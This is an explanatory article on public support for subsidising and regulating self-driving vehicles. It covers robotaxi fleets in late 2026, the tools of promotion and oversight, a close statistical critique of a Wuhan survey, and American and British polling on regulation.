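# Public support for regulating and subsidising self-driving vehicles, and how governments balance promotion with oversight

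## Self-driving vehicles and what governments do about them

A self-driving vehicle is one whose software does all the driving, at least in a defined area or set of conditions. The public has been able to buy rides in such vehicles since 2020 in the United States and since 2022 in China. Governments have spent money and loosened laws to bring the vehicles into use sooner, and they have also written safety rules, required permits and ordered some services off the road. In some surveys, most respondents want their government to do more of both.

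### Driver assistance and self-driving

Many new cars can steer or brake by themselves for part of a trip but are not self-driving vehicles. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels by how much a human still has to do. A Level 0 car at most warns the driver or brakes in an emergency. At Level 1 the software handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver keeps watching the road. A Level 3 car drives itself in limited conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, but someone in the driver's seat has to take over when the car signals. A Level 4 vehicle does all the driving within the area and conditions it is designed for, and if something fails it brings itself to a safe stop without anyone having to take over. A Level 5 vehicle could do the same on any road a human could manage, but nobody sells one.

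Self-driving vehicles, as defined above, begin at Level 4, because a Level 3 car still relies on a person as its reserve driver. People more often confuse Level 2 with Level 4, since both kinds of car steer and brake on their own. The partly automated systems in some Tesla, Mercedes-Benz and Ford models still generally need a human to oversee them, according to Gizmodo's *Most Americans Believe Driverless Cars Are Coming*. The level does not measure how well a system drives, so one that crosses a whole city without the driver touching the wheel is still Level 2 if the driver has to keep watching.

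A robotaxi is a self-driving vehicle that carries paying passengers with no driver. Customers order one through a phone app for trips inside the service area. Some services start with a limited group of riders and later open to more people. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its service to anyone with the app in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October 2026, according to its *From the road* (2026).

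Robotaxis still depend on remote human staff. Waymo's staff helped its Californian cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 times per 100 rides, according to Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Passengers in Tesla's two-seat Cybercab have no steering wheel or pedals, only a button that makes the car pull over when it is safe and connects them to support staff, according to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026).

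Self-driving vehicles also include lorries, delivery vans and privately owned cars. In November 2026 Tesla put the Cybercab on sale to select customers for $29,990, plus $299 a month for the self-driving software, as Sinkewicz reported in *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale* (2026).

### Where robotaxis run in late 2026

Waymo leads the American market. It was operating in 15 US cities at the end of October 2026 and listed 15 more as next (Hong, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026). It had about 4,000 cars that month and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). Hubbard's analysis of the detailed ride data published by California gives 1,528,823 Waymo rides there in September, about 357,000 a week and about 50 per cent more than a year earlier. In February, Waymo had provided a little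 over 400,000 rides a week across the whole country. Its Californian cars drove 47.9 per cent of their miles in the third quarter without a passenger, so other road users meet them more often than the ride counts suggest.

Tesla is much smaller. It had registered 420 autonomous vehicles in Texas, 45 of them Cybercabs, on the eve of the Cybercab's launch in Austin in September, according to Xinhua. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), said on launch day that it was evaluating the situation. By mid-November Tesla also served Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio, Tampa, Orlando and Miami. Kothari reported in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that drivers still supervised Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area because of California's rules. The Bay Area service is therefore not strictly a robotaxi service.

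In China, Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its quarterly filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide had more than 2,300 a month later, within a fleet of some 4,100 Level 4 vehicles of all kinds, according to *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site East Money (东方财富网). Together with Waymo's 4,000, that makes roughly 9,000 robotaxis. The world total is higher because it also includes Tesla's cars and those of Apollo Go, the service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, which has not published its fleet size.

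Baidu publishes a count of cities, which reached 30 worldwide by October 2026. That figure is not comparable with Waymo's 15. It includes cities at very different stages, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Baidu's Apollo Go sells fully driverless rides in Shenzhen and Dubai, but was still testing in London and on Hong Kong's airport island. Distance is a better comparison. Apollo Go's cars covered about 34 million kilometres in self-driving mode in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, while Waymo's covered 33.3 million miles, or about 54 million kilometres, in California alone.

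Services can also shrink. Apollo Go stopped taking paid orders throughout Wuhan, once its showcase city, after a number of its cars stopped abnormally there at the end of March 2026. Service later resumed in parts of the city. In November the company was running road tests in one district to prepare for a return in stages.

Outside the United States and China, the Gulf has gone furthest with self-driving vehicles, and WeRide alone has about 600 in the Middle East. Europe is mostly at the trial stage. In September, Pony.ai began driverless rides in Zagreb for invited passengers only. Waymo has announced plans for London, Tokyo, Singapore and Canada, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026).

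### Promotion and oversight

Promotion is anything a government does to speed up the use of self-driving vehicles, whether with money or by easing the law. When public money lowers the cost of developing, running or using the vehicles, it is a subsidy. The main tools are these:

- Research grants. In 2015 the British government set aside £100 million for research into "intelligent mobility", chiefly self-driving technology, and asked industry to match it.
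- Funded pilots. The US Department of Transportation divided about $60 million among eight demonstration projects in 2019.
- Fare support. A federal grant let university students in Arlington, Texas, ride free in a small fleet of automated cars, each with an attendant on board.
- Exemptions, meaning official leave to put a vehicle on the road although it does not meet a standard that regulators wrote for human drivers. NHTSA gave one in 2020 to the delivery company Nuro, whose small van had no mirrors or windscreen.
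- Bars on local restrictions, which lawyers call pre-emption. Texas took away its cities' power to regulate self-driving vehicles in 2017.

Oversight covers the rules, permits, monitoring and penalties that governments use to keep the vehicles safe:

- Entry permits. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission gave Waymo permission to widen its service to 18 counties, with San Diego and Sacramento among the new places, as Hubbard noted.
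- Technical standards. A United Nations regulation for Level 3 lane-keeping systems normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car starts to stop itself.
- Incident reports. Waymo reported 201 collisions to the Californian commission for the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles. The count includes any contact, however minor.
- Recalls, in which a manufacturer has to correct a safety defect, often with a software update. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because some of its cars had driven past stopped school buses.
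- Fines. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, agreed in 2024 to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for leaving details out of its reports on a crash.
- Suspension. After that same crash, in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits in October 2023.

Some measures both promote self-driving vehicles and oversee them. One example is a law that lets companies apply for a permit to run vehicles with nobody at the wheel. The law provides oversight because a company has to satisfy the regulator before it starts and can lose the permit afterwards. If the older law required a human driver, the new one also makes a business legal for the first time and gives investors some certainty about what the company may do. Pony.ai obtained a demonstration licence in Guangzhou in April 2026 and has used it to extend its service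 into more of the city's core districts. According to 虎嗅网's analysis, permission to drop the safety driver, use more roads, charge fares and add cars changes how much a company can earn in a city and what it has to spend.

So whether a permit requirement counts as promotion or oversight depends on what the law was before. Where companies could already run driverless cars freely, a new permit requirement mostly restricts them. Kothari noted that Tesla has concentrated its robotaxis in Texas and Florida because it meets fewer regulatory obstacles there. Where nobody could run driverless cars, the same requirement does much to promote them by allowing companies to operate legally. A survey respondent who asks for "clear rules" might have either situation in mind.

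When a government gives a company a grant on the condition that it shares safety data, the money is promotion and the condition is oversight. The US Department of Transportation's 2019 demonstration grants required winners to provide data that the department could use for safety analysis and for writing rules. This form of oversight is weak in one respect, because it binds only the companies that want the money. A company that prefers to keep its data private can turn down the grant and keep driving, whereas Waymo cannot opt out of reporting its collisions in California.

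A company's own discount belongs on neither list, although riders may well mistake it for public support because they can't easily find out who covers the rest of a low fare. In Wuhan, Baidu funded the discounts on Apollo Go's early fares. Private money also funds Waymo's expansion. According to Hong, the Alphabet division that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division also holds other businesses, but shareholders rather than taxpayers bear its losses. Confusion about who pays can distort survey results, since a rider who agrees that the government should "keep subsidising" robotaxis may be endorsing a policy that the government never had.

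### How the surveys measure opinion

Many surveys on this subject ask respondents how much they agree with a statement, such as "The government should subsidise self-driving vehicles". The answers usually form a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" through "neither" to "strongly agree". This format is called a Likert scale, after the psychologist Rensis Likert, who introduced it in 1932. Researchers then report either the share of people who agree or the average answer, numbered from 1 to 5. An average can hide division among respondents, because it is 3 both when everyone chooses "neither" and when half strongly agree and half strongly disagree.

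Respondents judge each statement separately, so they can agree both that the government should spend more on self-driving vehicles and that it should regulate them more strictly, without giving anything up or having to choose between the two.

Two majorities may also consist partly of different people. If 70 per cent of a sample agree with the first statement and 70 per cent with the second, the share who agree with both could be anywhere from 40 per cent (70 + 70 − 100) to 70 per cent. With two majorities of 55 per cent, the overlap could be as small as 10 per cent. To find out how many people want both things, researchers must compare each person's answers to the two statements.

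Other surveys ask respondents to choose an answer on a scale rather than agree or disagree with a statement. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked American adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car, and seven in ten answered "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026). This wording is less prone to acquiescence, the tendency of some respondents to agree with statements regardless of their content.

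The results also depend on who answers. The most dependable way to get a representative sample, one that resembles the population being studied, is to draw people from that population at random. This also lets researchers calculate the error due to chance. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 3 percentage points either way for an even split among 1,000 people. Many online surveys instead recruit volunteers and match them to the census by age, sex and region. Matching corrects imbalances in those traits, but the volunteers may still be keener on new technology than the rest of the population.

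A survey of users can show what riders think of their rides, but it is a poor guide to public opinion. About one in ten Americans told Gallup they had ridden in a driverless car, according to Gizmodo. Suppose 80 per cent of riders and 40 per cent of everyone else favour a subsidy. Public support would then be 44 per cent, but a survey of riders would show 80 per cent. Interviewing 10,000 riders instead of 500 would only make the 80 per cent estimate more precise. The experience of riding may not explain the gap, because riders were already people who lived in the service area, installed the app and were willing to get into a car with no driver.

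## A survey in Wuhan that found support for both subsidy and stricter rules

Most researchers studying attitudes to robotaxis have asked people to imagine a service they have never used. Cai and Wang (2026), in *From Trial to Deployment*, surveyed people in Wuhan, where Baidu's Apollo Go was already running driverless cars in ordinary traffic. About 78 per cent of respondents supported government funding to promote robotaxis, and about 77 per cent thought that existing law and oversight were too weak. Cai and Wang mainly wanted to explain why people choose robotaxis, and only four of the 25 statements in their questionnaire concern policy.

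### How the survey worked

From 17 to 21 October 2024, the researchers handed out 600 questionnaires on the street at more than 40 Apollo Go pick-up and drop-off points and got 221 back. An online round from 8 to 17 March 2025 added 211 responses. Each respondent received 15 yuan, about two US dollars. Most people needed ten to twelve minutes, so the researchers discarded responses completed in under seven, which left 336 valid responses out of 432.

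Respondents first gave some details about themselves and said whether they had ridden with Apollo Go. They then ranked four ways of travelling (robotaxi, taxi or ride-hailing car, public transport and private car) for each of ten trips between 4 and 18 kilometres long. The times and prices came from real apps. For a 4.7-kilometre trip in the evening rush hour, for example, the robotaxi cost 10.42 yuan and took 19 minutes, the taxi cost 12 yuan and took 18 minutes, and public transport cost 2 yuan and took 34 minutes. Finally, respondents rated the 25 statements on a five-point Likert scale.

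By the time of the street round, people in Wuhan had heard a lot about robotaxis. Apollo Go had about 400 driverless cars in the city that October, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Apollo Go’s robotaxi service in China a glimpse into future of transport*. The service had also become a national controversy three months earlier. For *Recent Surge in Public Interest in Transportation*, Wang (2024) collected 36,096 posts from January to July 2024 on the Chinese social network Weibo, and nearly 90 per cent of those about Apollo Go dated from July. Sixth Tone reported at the time that the argument was about road safety and jobs.

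### Who answered

Of the respondents, 134 (39.9 per cent) had never ridden in an Apollo Go car, although the abstract describes the respondents as "actual users". Cai and Wang do not give separate results for riders and non-riders.

They also write that the sample closely matches the population of Wuhan. That is roughly true for sex but far from true for age. About 83 per cent of respondents were between 20 and 39, and only 14 people, about 4 per cent, were over 50. In the 2020 census figures on City Population's *Wŭhàn Shì*, people aged 20 to 39 make up 44 per cent of residents aged 20 or over, and people aged 50 or over, who number nearly four million, make up 40 per cent. The sample was also well educated, with 63 per cent holding at least a bachelor's degree. If older or less educated people in Wuhan are warier of robotaxis, the survey overstates support for funding them, by an amount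 that can't be worked out from its published figures.

About 20 per cent of the ride-hailing drivers asked to take part did so, compared with about 50 per cent of other people, because the drivers saw the robotaxis as direct competitors. Fortune (2024) had reported growing anxiety among drivers that August, and quoted a resident who wanted the government to "balance jobs and tech".

The refusals may have distorted the results less than they seem to. If the two response rates describe the street round, about 260 of the 600 questionnaires went to drivers and about 50 drivers answered, so drivers would still make up a much larger share of the sample than of Wuhan's 12 million residents. A likelier source of error is that the drivers who answered were less hostile than those who refused.

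### What respondents wanted from government

The table gives the four policy statements in Cai and Wang's English wording, plus one statement about fares. "AT" stands for autonomous taxi.

| Statement | Disagree | Neutral | Agree | Of whom strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I support government funding for promoting ATs" | 4.3% | 17.7% | 78.0% | 27.5% |
| "Policies should be designed to encourage widespread AT adoption" | 5.2% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 24.6% |
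| "Regulations should ensure AT technology's safe implementation" | 3.6% | 11.5% | 84.9% | 37.4% |
| "Current legislation and oversight of ATs are insufficient and need strengthening" | 8.2% | 15.1% | 76.7% | 34.1% |
| Would keep using robotaxis often at taxi fares or slightly above | 34.4% | 29.2% | 36.4% | 11.8% |

The funding statement does not specify whether the money would pay for research, roadside sensors, cheaper rides or something else, so a respondent who favoured sensors but opposed cheaper rides could still agree with it. Cai and Wang nevertheless summarise the result as support for "government subsidies and resource allocation". The statement also gives no cost, so respondents did not have to consider higher taxes or less money for buses.

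The safety statement drew the most agreement, and no one strongly disagreed with it. But it is the least informative of the four, because someone who thinks the present rules are adequate can still agree that rules should keep robotaxis safe. Only the statement on current legislation and oversight is about making the rules stricter, and even respondents who agreed with it might want a clearer law on who pays after a crash rather than tougher inspections.

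The "current legislation" also changed during the survey, because Wuhan's own regulation to promote these vehicles took effect in March 2025, the month of the online round, according to Caixin Global (2025). Cai and Wang combine both rounds, so their results don't show whether opinion shifted between them. All respondents answered at least a year before the Apollo Go breakdown of March 2026, which affected at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

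Respondents were much less willing to pay more themselves. Existing fares were affordable to 58 per cent, but only 36 per cent said they would keep using robotaxis often if fares matched or slightly exceeded taxi fares. It is hard to say how large a rise they had in mind. Cai and Wang put Apollo Go's fares at roughly a third of taxi fares, but the robotaxi was only 13 per cent cheaper in the rush-hour trip described above. The question was also a poor fit for the 40 per cent who had never used the service and so had no frequent use to continue.

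All four policy statements invite agreement, so some respondents may have agreed regardless of their views. The answers on fares show that respondents did not simply agree with everything. However, 225 people agreed that robotaxi rides are comfortable, while only 202 people in the sample had taken one with Apollo Go, so at least 23 agreed without having taken such a ride.

### How many people wanted both

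Cai and Wang report the answers to each statement separately and do not count the people who agreed with any two. The majorities are large enough, however, to guarantee a big overlap. At least 54.7 per cent of respondents must have agreed with both statements:

78.0 + 76.7 − 100 = 54.7

The true figure could be as high as 76.7 per cent.

At most 12.5 per cent of respondents took opposite sides on the two statements, since only 4.3 per cent disagreed with funding and only 8.2 per cent disagreed that oversight is insufficient. The two majorities in this sample therefore did not come from separate camps of enthusiasts and sceptics. However, people who agreed with both statements may not have felt strongly about both. Some 27.5 per cent strongly agreed with funding and 34.1 per cent strongly agreed that oversight is insufficient, but these could be entirely different people.

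The answers of about 31 people seem to be missing from these percentages, and Cai and Wang do not explain why. The figures for age, education and riding experience fit a sample of 336 people, but the percentages for the 25 statements fit 305. For example, some answers are published as 0.33 per cent, which is one person out of 305, whereas one out of 336 would be 0.30 per cent.

Of 305 respondents, 238 backed funding and 234 called oversight insufficient, so at least 167 (238 + 234 − 305) held both views. Even if none of the 31 people with missing answers did, those 167 would still be just under half of the full 336.

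Of the 305 respondents, 194 did not agree that they would keep riding often at taxi prices. By the same calculation, at least 127 people, or 42 per cent of the sample, supported public money for robotaxis without saying they would often pay a taxi fare for one. Some of them may have wanted the government to keep their rides cheap. Others may not travel by taxi often but still think the technology is good for the city.

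### Which answers went together

Cai and Wang used exploratory factor analysis to see which answers were related, since two opinions can both be popular without being connected. The method identifies sets of answers that rise and fall together from one person to the next. If people who call robotaxis safe also tend to call them reliable and comfortable, those answers are treated as signs of a single underlying attitude, called a factor. Each answer has a loading on each factor, usually between −1 and 1, which works roughly like a correlation. A loading near zero means the answer has little to do with the attitude, and a negative loading means people who score high on the attitude tend to disagree with the statement.

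The analysis covered the 25 statements and traits such as age, income and education, and produced six factors. The largest is mainly about trust in the technology. It includes the statements that robotaxis are safe (a loading of 0.54) and that the technology is reliable and stable (0.49). Three of the policy statements also load on it: government funding (0.83), policies to encourage adoption (0.65) and regulation for safety (0.46). Funding has the highest loading of any statement on this factor, above enjoying "the technological feel" of the ride (0.69). In this sample, the people who trusted and enjoyed robotaxis were largely the ones who wanted the government to fund their spread.

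Factor analysis cannot establish whether people want to fund a technology because they already trust it or whether official backing creates that trust. *Decoding urban adoption of AI‑driven cabs* (2026), a study of driverless taxis in China, recommends government endorsement of pilot lanes to strengthen consumer trust, which assumes that official support creates trust at least sometimes.

The statement that oversight is insufficient is not part of this group, because its loading on the trust factor is below 0.3, the cutoff below which Cai and Wang omit loadings. Its only reported loading is −0.46, on a different factor, where the statement about riding at taxi prices has a loading of 0.67. The opposite signs mean that people who would keep using robotaxis at taxi prices were less likely to think that oversight needs strengthening. The connection is modest, with an implied correlation of about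 −0.3 (the product of the two loadings).

Most respondents wanted public funding and most wanted stronger oversight, but whether someone held the first view is probably a poor guide to whether they held the second. If the two answers were unrelated, about 60 per cent of people would agree with both (0.780 × 0.767), which is well within the possible range of 55 to 77 per cent. The survey is therefore good evidence that many people hold both opinions, but much weaker evidence that they think of funding and stricter rules as belonging together.

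It also suggests caution in interpreting the 85 per cent who want regulation to ensure safety. Wanting such regulation is associated with trust in robotaxis, while complaining about current oversight is not. Counting both results as "support for stricter regulation" would combine a fairly contented group with a more critical one.

The factor analysis is a rough guide. Its six factors together account for 36.8 per cent of the variation in the answers. The factor that includes the complaint about oversight is based on just two statements, and researchers usually want at least three before relying heavily on a factor.

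### What the survey cannot show about why people choose robotaxis

Cai and Wang then tried to predict how often each respondent would rank the robotaxi first across the ten trips. About half did so for five trips or more. They used structural equation modelling, which estimates both people's underlying attitudes from their answers and how strongly each attitude is linked to behaviour. They conclude that "Cost Sensitivity" (coefficient 0.79) and "Behavioral Intention" (0.29) have the strongest influence. They therefore suggest that aggressive fare subsidies, among other measures, could make the public more accepting.

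Their own figures do not support the conclusion. A t-value is an estimate divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if its t-value is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The t-values were 0.44 for cost sensitivity and 0.42 for behavioural intention. If cost sensitivity had no effect, chance alone would produce a t-value at least as far from zero as 0.44 about two times in three.

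The standard error for cost sensitivity is 5.79. Multiplying it by the t-value gives an unstandardised effect of about 2.5, which corresponds to the standardised 0.79. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the unstandardised effect runs from roughly −9 to 14, so the data are compatible with a large positive effect, a large negative one or none.

The model fits the data well by the standard measures, as Cai and Wang point out. For example, its comparative fit index is 0.956, above the recommended minimum of 0.95. But these measures show how closely the model as a whole reproduces the correlations among the answers, not whether any one influence differs from zero. A model can fit well and still have very large standard errors, for instance when its factors overlap so much that it cannot separate their effects.

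Surveys of this type can give clearer results. *Determinants and the Moderating Effects of Individual Characteristics on Autonomous Vehicle Adoption*, a 2022 Chinese study, found that policies on finance, information, convenience and legislation were each related to adoption (p < 0.001). This makes the Wuhan result harder to excuse as normal for the field.

The label "Cost Sensitivity" is also misleading. In the factor analysis, people who score high on this factor tend to be willing to keep riding at taxi prices, which means they are less sensitive to cost. If the factor kept the same direction in the final model, a positive coefficient would mean that people who worry less about price choose robotaxis more often, which would be a poor argument for cheaper fares.

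The coefficient for trust and policy support is also negative, which would mean that people who favoured funding robotaxis were less inclined to ride in them. Cai and Wang do not emphasise this result, and the estimates are too unstable to justify doing so. The model's failure does not affect the shares of people who agreed with each statement, because those shares do not come from the model.

### Other surveys in the same city

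A larger survey in Wuhan, a month before the street round, also found strong demand for government action. A team at City University of Hong Kong questioned 1,163 residents in September 2024, according to CityUHK (2024). Of these, 94.1 per cent thought the government should set clear regulations to protect passengers and govern how the technology is used, and 91.7 per cent wanted it to design dedicated lanes for self-driving vehicles and establish comprehensive traffic rules. The survey also found that 86.5 per cent thought robotaxi companies should be responsible for accidents their vehicles cause.

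At least 85.8 per cent of that sample must have wanted both the clear regulations and the dedicated lanes with their traffic rules. This is weaker evidence than it looks that people want promotion and oversight together. Dedicated lanes would help robotaxi companies, but the survey question described them as a way to reduce accidents and tied them to traffic rules, so someone who cared only about safety would have had good reason to agree.

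Confidence in robotaxis differs a good deal between surveys of Wuhan. About 66 per cent of Cai and Wang's respondents agreed that robotaxis are safe to use, while 79.8 per cent of CityUHK's were satisfied with their safety. Pearls and Irritations mentions a third survey, by two Chinese research institutes, in which more than 90 per cent regarded self-driving as safer than human driving. The questions differed, and presumably the respondents did too. Neither of the other two surveys has a published figure on public support for government funding, so the finding that people in Wuhan want both subsidy and stricter oversight rests on Cai and Wang's 305 responses.

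## Support for regulation and for public money in the United States and Britain

Most people in the United States and Britain would rather not ride in a self-driving vehicle, and large majorities in both countries want regulation. Most respondents in Wuhan also wanted stronger oversight, but about two-thirds thought the cars were safe. Few pollsters have asked about public money. In the one direct American result, about 20 per cent supported it, while in Wuhan 78 per cent supported government funding for robotaxis.

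The Pew Research Center has some of the best evidence on Americans' wariness of self-driving cars, because it recruits its panel from randomly chosen addresses. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reported Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults. In the survey, 71 per cent expected to feel uncomfortable as passengers, including 43 per cent who would be "not at all" comfortable. Only 7 per cent would be extremely or very comfortable.

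In January, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults how willing they would be to ride in a fully driverless car if the law allowed it. About 68 per cent were unwilling and 23 per cent willing. Britons were also the most wary nationality in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*.

### Four separate opinions

A person can support further development of self-driving vehicles but oppose robotaxis in their own town, object to paying for them through taxes, and want strict rules for any on the road. A single figure for "public support" does not distinguish between these views.

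The table gives one result for each opinion in each country, where a result exists. The results on development and the British result on regulation come from *Driverless Futures?* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2022). The American results on permission and regulation come from YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a poll of 1,112 adult citizens, and the British result on permission comes from YouGov's January poll. The only figure on public money comes from Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car*.

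| Opinion | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the technology | 58% for, 35% against (early 2022) | 52% for, 39% against (late 2021) |
| Allowing the vehicles | 31% would allow driverless taxis in their city or town, 51% would not (May 2026) | 20% would allow fully driverless cars on British roads, 62% would not (January 2026) |
| Spending public money | About 20% support public investment in infrastructure for the vehicles (February–March 2026) | No direct figure |
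| Regulating the vehicles | 71% want more regulation, 6% want less (May 2026) | 73% want national governments to regulate (late 2021) |

### Developing the technology

In their surveys on self-driving vehicles, Tennant and colleagues asked people, as citizens, what they wanted to happen on the roads. Most surveys on the subject treat respondents as possible customers. The questions drew on more than 50 expert interviews and an earlier programme of public discussions. In Britain, 4,860 people completed the questionnaire at the end of 2021. Early in 2022, the researchers put nearly the same questions to 1,890 Americans and published those results in a companion report. Both samples came from commercial online panels, and the researchers advise caution in applying the results to the whole population.

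Respondents first wrote down what came to mind when they heard the term "self-driving vehicles". In Britain, 55 per cent wrote something negative and 15 per cent something positive. After reading a definition, 52 per cent said the technology should be developed, though more answered "maybe yes" (30 per cent) than "definitely yes" (22 per cent). Only 24 per cent said they would be comfortable riding in such a vehicle.

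Tennant and colleagues think people have a distant future in mind when they answer a general question, but imagine riding in a self-driving vehicle now when asked about doing so. On five general questions, 28 per cent of respondents answered negatively every time and 8 per cent positively every time. The remaining respondents, nearly two-thirds, gave a mixture of answers or were neutral on at least one question.

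Some of the support may be resignation. Sixty per cent of British respondents agreed that self-driving vehicles are coming "whether we want them or not", and those who agreed were more likely to favour development (a correlation of 0.41). In the United States, Gallup found that the share of people who expect driverless cars to be in common use within five years rose from 19 per cent in 2018 to 31 per cent in October 2025, but the share who would own or lease one stayed at 19 per cent.

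In a May 2026 YouGov survey, 32 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars, and 61 per cent were not. In 2022, 58 per cent favoured development, but the difference does not show that support has collapsed, because a person can think companies should be free to continue without being enthusiastic about the product.

Neither question mentions the government. Someone who wants the technology developed may expect Alphabet and Tesla to pay the whole cost, so these results are a poor measure of support for government promotion.

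### Allowing robotaxis locally

Support is lower when people are asked about having the vehicles where they live. In YouGov's May poll, 31 per cent of Americans supported allowing driverless taxis in their city or town, 51 per cent opposed it and 18 per cent were not sure. Opponents also felt more strongly, with 30 per cent strongly opposed and 8 per cent strongly in favour.

Opinion had barely changed in a year and a half. In late 2024, YouGov found 32 per cent in favour and 54 per cent against. Each poll has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the small differences could be due to chance. Robotaxis had spread to more American cities over that period, with no visible effect on national opinion.

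Support for driverless taxis was higher in the West, where 38 per cent of respondents would allow them locally and 42 per cent would not, than in the Northeast, where 24 per cent would and 61 per cent would not. In the West, 48 per cent said driverless taxis were already available in their state, compared with 11 per cent in the Northeast. Seeing the cars every day may have made people in the West more comfortable with them, but companies may also have started where they expected more support.

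The American *Driverless Futures?* survey included 152 people from Maricopa County, Arizona, where companies had run self-driving vehicles in the Phoenix area for several years. These residents viewed the vehicles slightly more favourably than other Americans did, but slightly less favourably than the 206 Southwesterners in the national sample. Only three of the 152 had used a self-driving service. There is therefore no sign in this small sample that living near the vehicles, without riding in them, makes people much keener on them.

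In Britain, 62 per cent of YouGov's January respondents opposed allowing fully driverless cars on the country's roads, 20 per cent were in favour and 18 per cent did not know. Opposition was lower in London, where several companies want to start services. A June poll of 1,053 Londoners found 42 per cent against the use of autonomous passenger vehicles in the city and 29 per cent in favour, according to the London Assembly's *42% of Londoners oppose introduction of robocabs* (2026). The two polls asked different questions, and it is unclear how much of the gap is due to that and how much to the people surveyed.

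British support probably did not fall sharply between 2021, when 52 per cent favoured development of the cars, and 2026, when 20 per cent would permit them. Those figures answer different questions, and the share of Britons open to riding barely changed, with 24 per cent comfortable with the idea in 2021 and 23 per cent willing in 2026. The wording of the riding questions also differed, but a large fall in support would probably have shown up in the answers. More likely, many people are content for the technology to exist as long as it stays off their roads for now.

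### More regulation in the United States

YouGov's May poll asked whether driverless cars should be "more regulated or less regulated". Seventy-one per cent of respondents wanted more regulation, including 49 per cent of respondents who chose "much more". Eleven per cent wanted no change, 6 per cent wanted less and 12 per cent were not sure. People's tendency to agree with survey statements can't easily explain this result, because the question asked them to choose a direction.

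The next table shows how answers to this question and to the one about local taxis varied by age and party.

| Group | More regulation | No change | Less regulation | Would allow driverless taxis locally | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 11% | 6% | 31% | 51% |
| Aged 18–29 | 53% | 17% | 16% | 39% | 38% |
| Aged 30–44 | 60% | 19% | 4% | 39% | 43% |
| Aged 45–64 | 79% | 6% | 4% | 29% | 56% |
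| Aged 65 and over | 87% | 3% | 2% | 18% | 65% |
| Democrats | 76% | 8% | 9% | 34% | 52% |
| Independents | 70% | 8% | 5% | 24% | 54% |
| Republicans | 66% | 18% | 6% | 37% | 47% |

A majority of every group supports more regulation, but support differs much more by age than by party. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups is 34 points. The gap between Democrats and Republicans is 10 points, though the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 point to 19. This range allows for the extra uncertainty from weighting. YouGov puts the margin of error at 3.9 points, compared with 2.9 for a simple random sample of 1,112 people.

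The age groups most in favour of regulation are also the least willing to have robotaxis in their town. The national totals show that this is not just a difference between generations. Overall, 71 per cent want more regulation and only 31 per cent would allow local driverless taxis, so at least 40 per cent (71 − 31) want more regulation without supporting the taxis. They are a majority of those who want more regulation, though some were unsure about the taxis rather than opposed.

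The share of people who want both more regulation and local robotaxis could be anywhere from 2 per cent (71 + 31 − 100) to 31 per cent, because YouGov's published tables do not show how individuals combined the two answers.

Respondents who chose "much more regulated" could have wanted anything from an outright ban on the cars to faster incident reports. Many probably knew little about the existing rules, since 40 per cent did not know whether driverless taxis were available in their state. The poll is good evidence that Americans want the government to be stricter, but it doesn't show which rules they would tighten. Interested parties have asked most of the more specific questions. For example, a campaign group's Texas poll, reported in FOX 4's *Poll* (2026), found large majorities for compulsory collision reports.

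Some of the demand may reflect worry about artificial intelligence in general rather than about self-driving vehicles in particular. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 per cent wanted more regulation of AI and 12 per cent wanted less. Support was higher among Democrats (74 per cent) than Republicans (61 per cent), much as it was for driverless cars.

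According to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), Peng found in 2020 that American liberals were more likely to support self-driving cars and conservatives were more likely to express concern. In YouGov's poll, however, Republicans were about as willing as Democrats to allow robotaxis locally and somewhat less likely to want more regulation. The results don't directly conflict, because ideology and party are different, but the poll gives little reason to describe wariness as a conservative attitude today.

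In 2022, 65 per cent of Americans surveyed agreed that the federal government should regulate self-driving vehicles, and 68 per cent wanted international standards. In Batur and Pendyala's survey of early 2026, about three-quarters thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation. That view is in tension with state laws that stop cities from regulating robotaxis, such as the one Texas passed in 2017, although "a say" could mean anything from a public meeting to a veto.

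### Regulation and confidence in Britain

In the British *Driverless Futures?* survey, 73 per cent agreed that national governments should regulate self-driving vehicles, and 81 per cent agreed that there should be international standards. Only 3 per cent disagreed with the second statement. Support for both was somewhat higher than in the United States.

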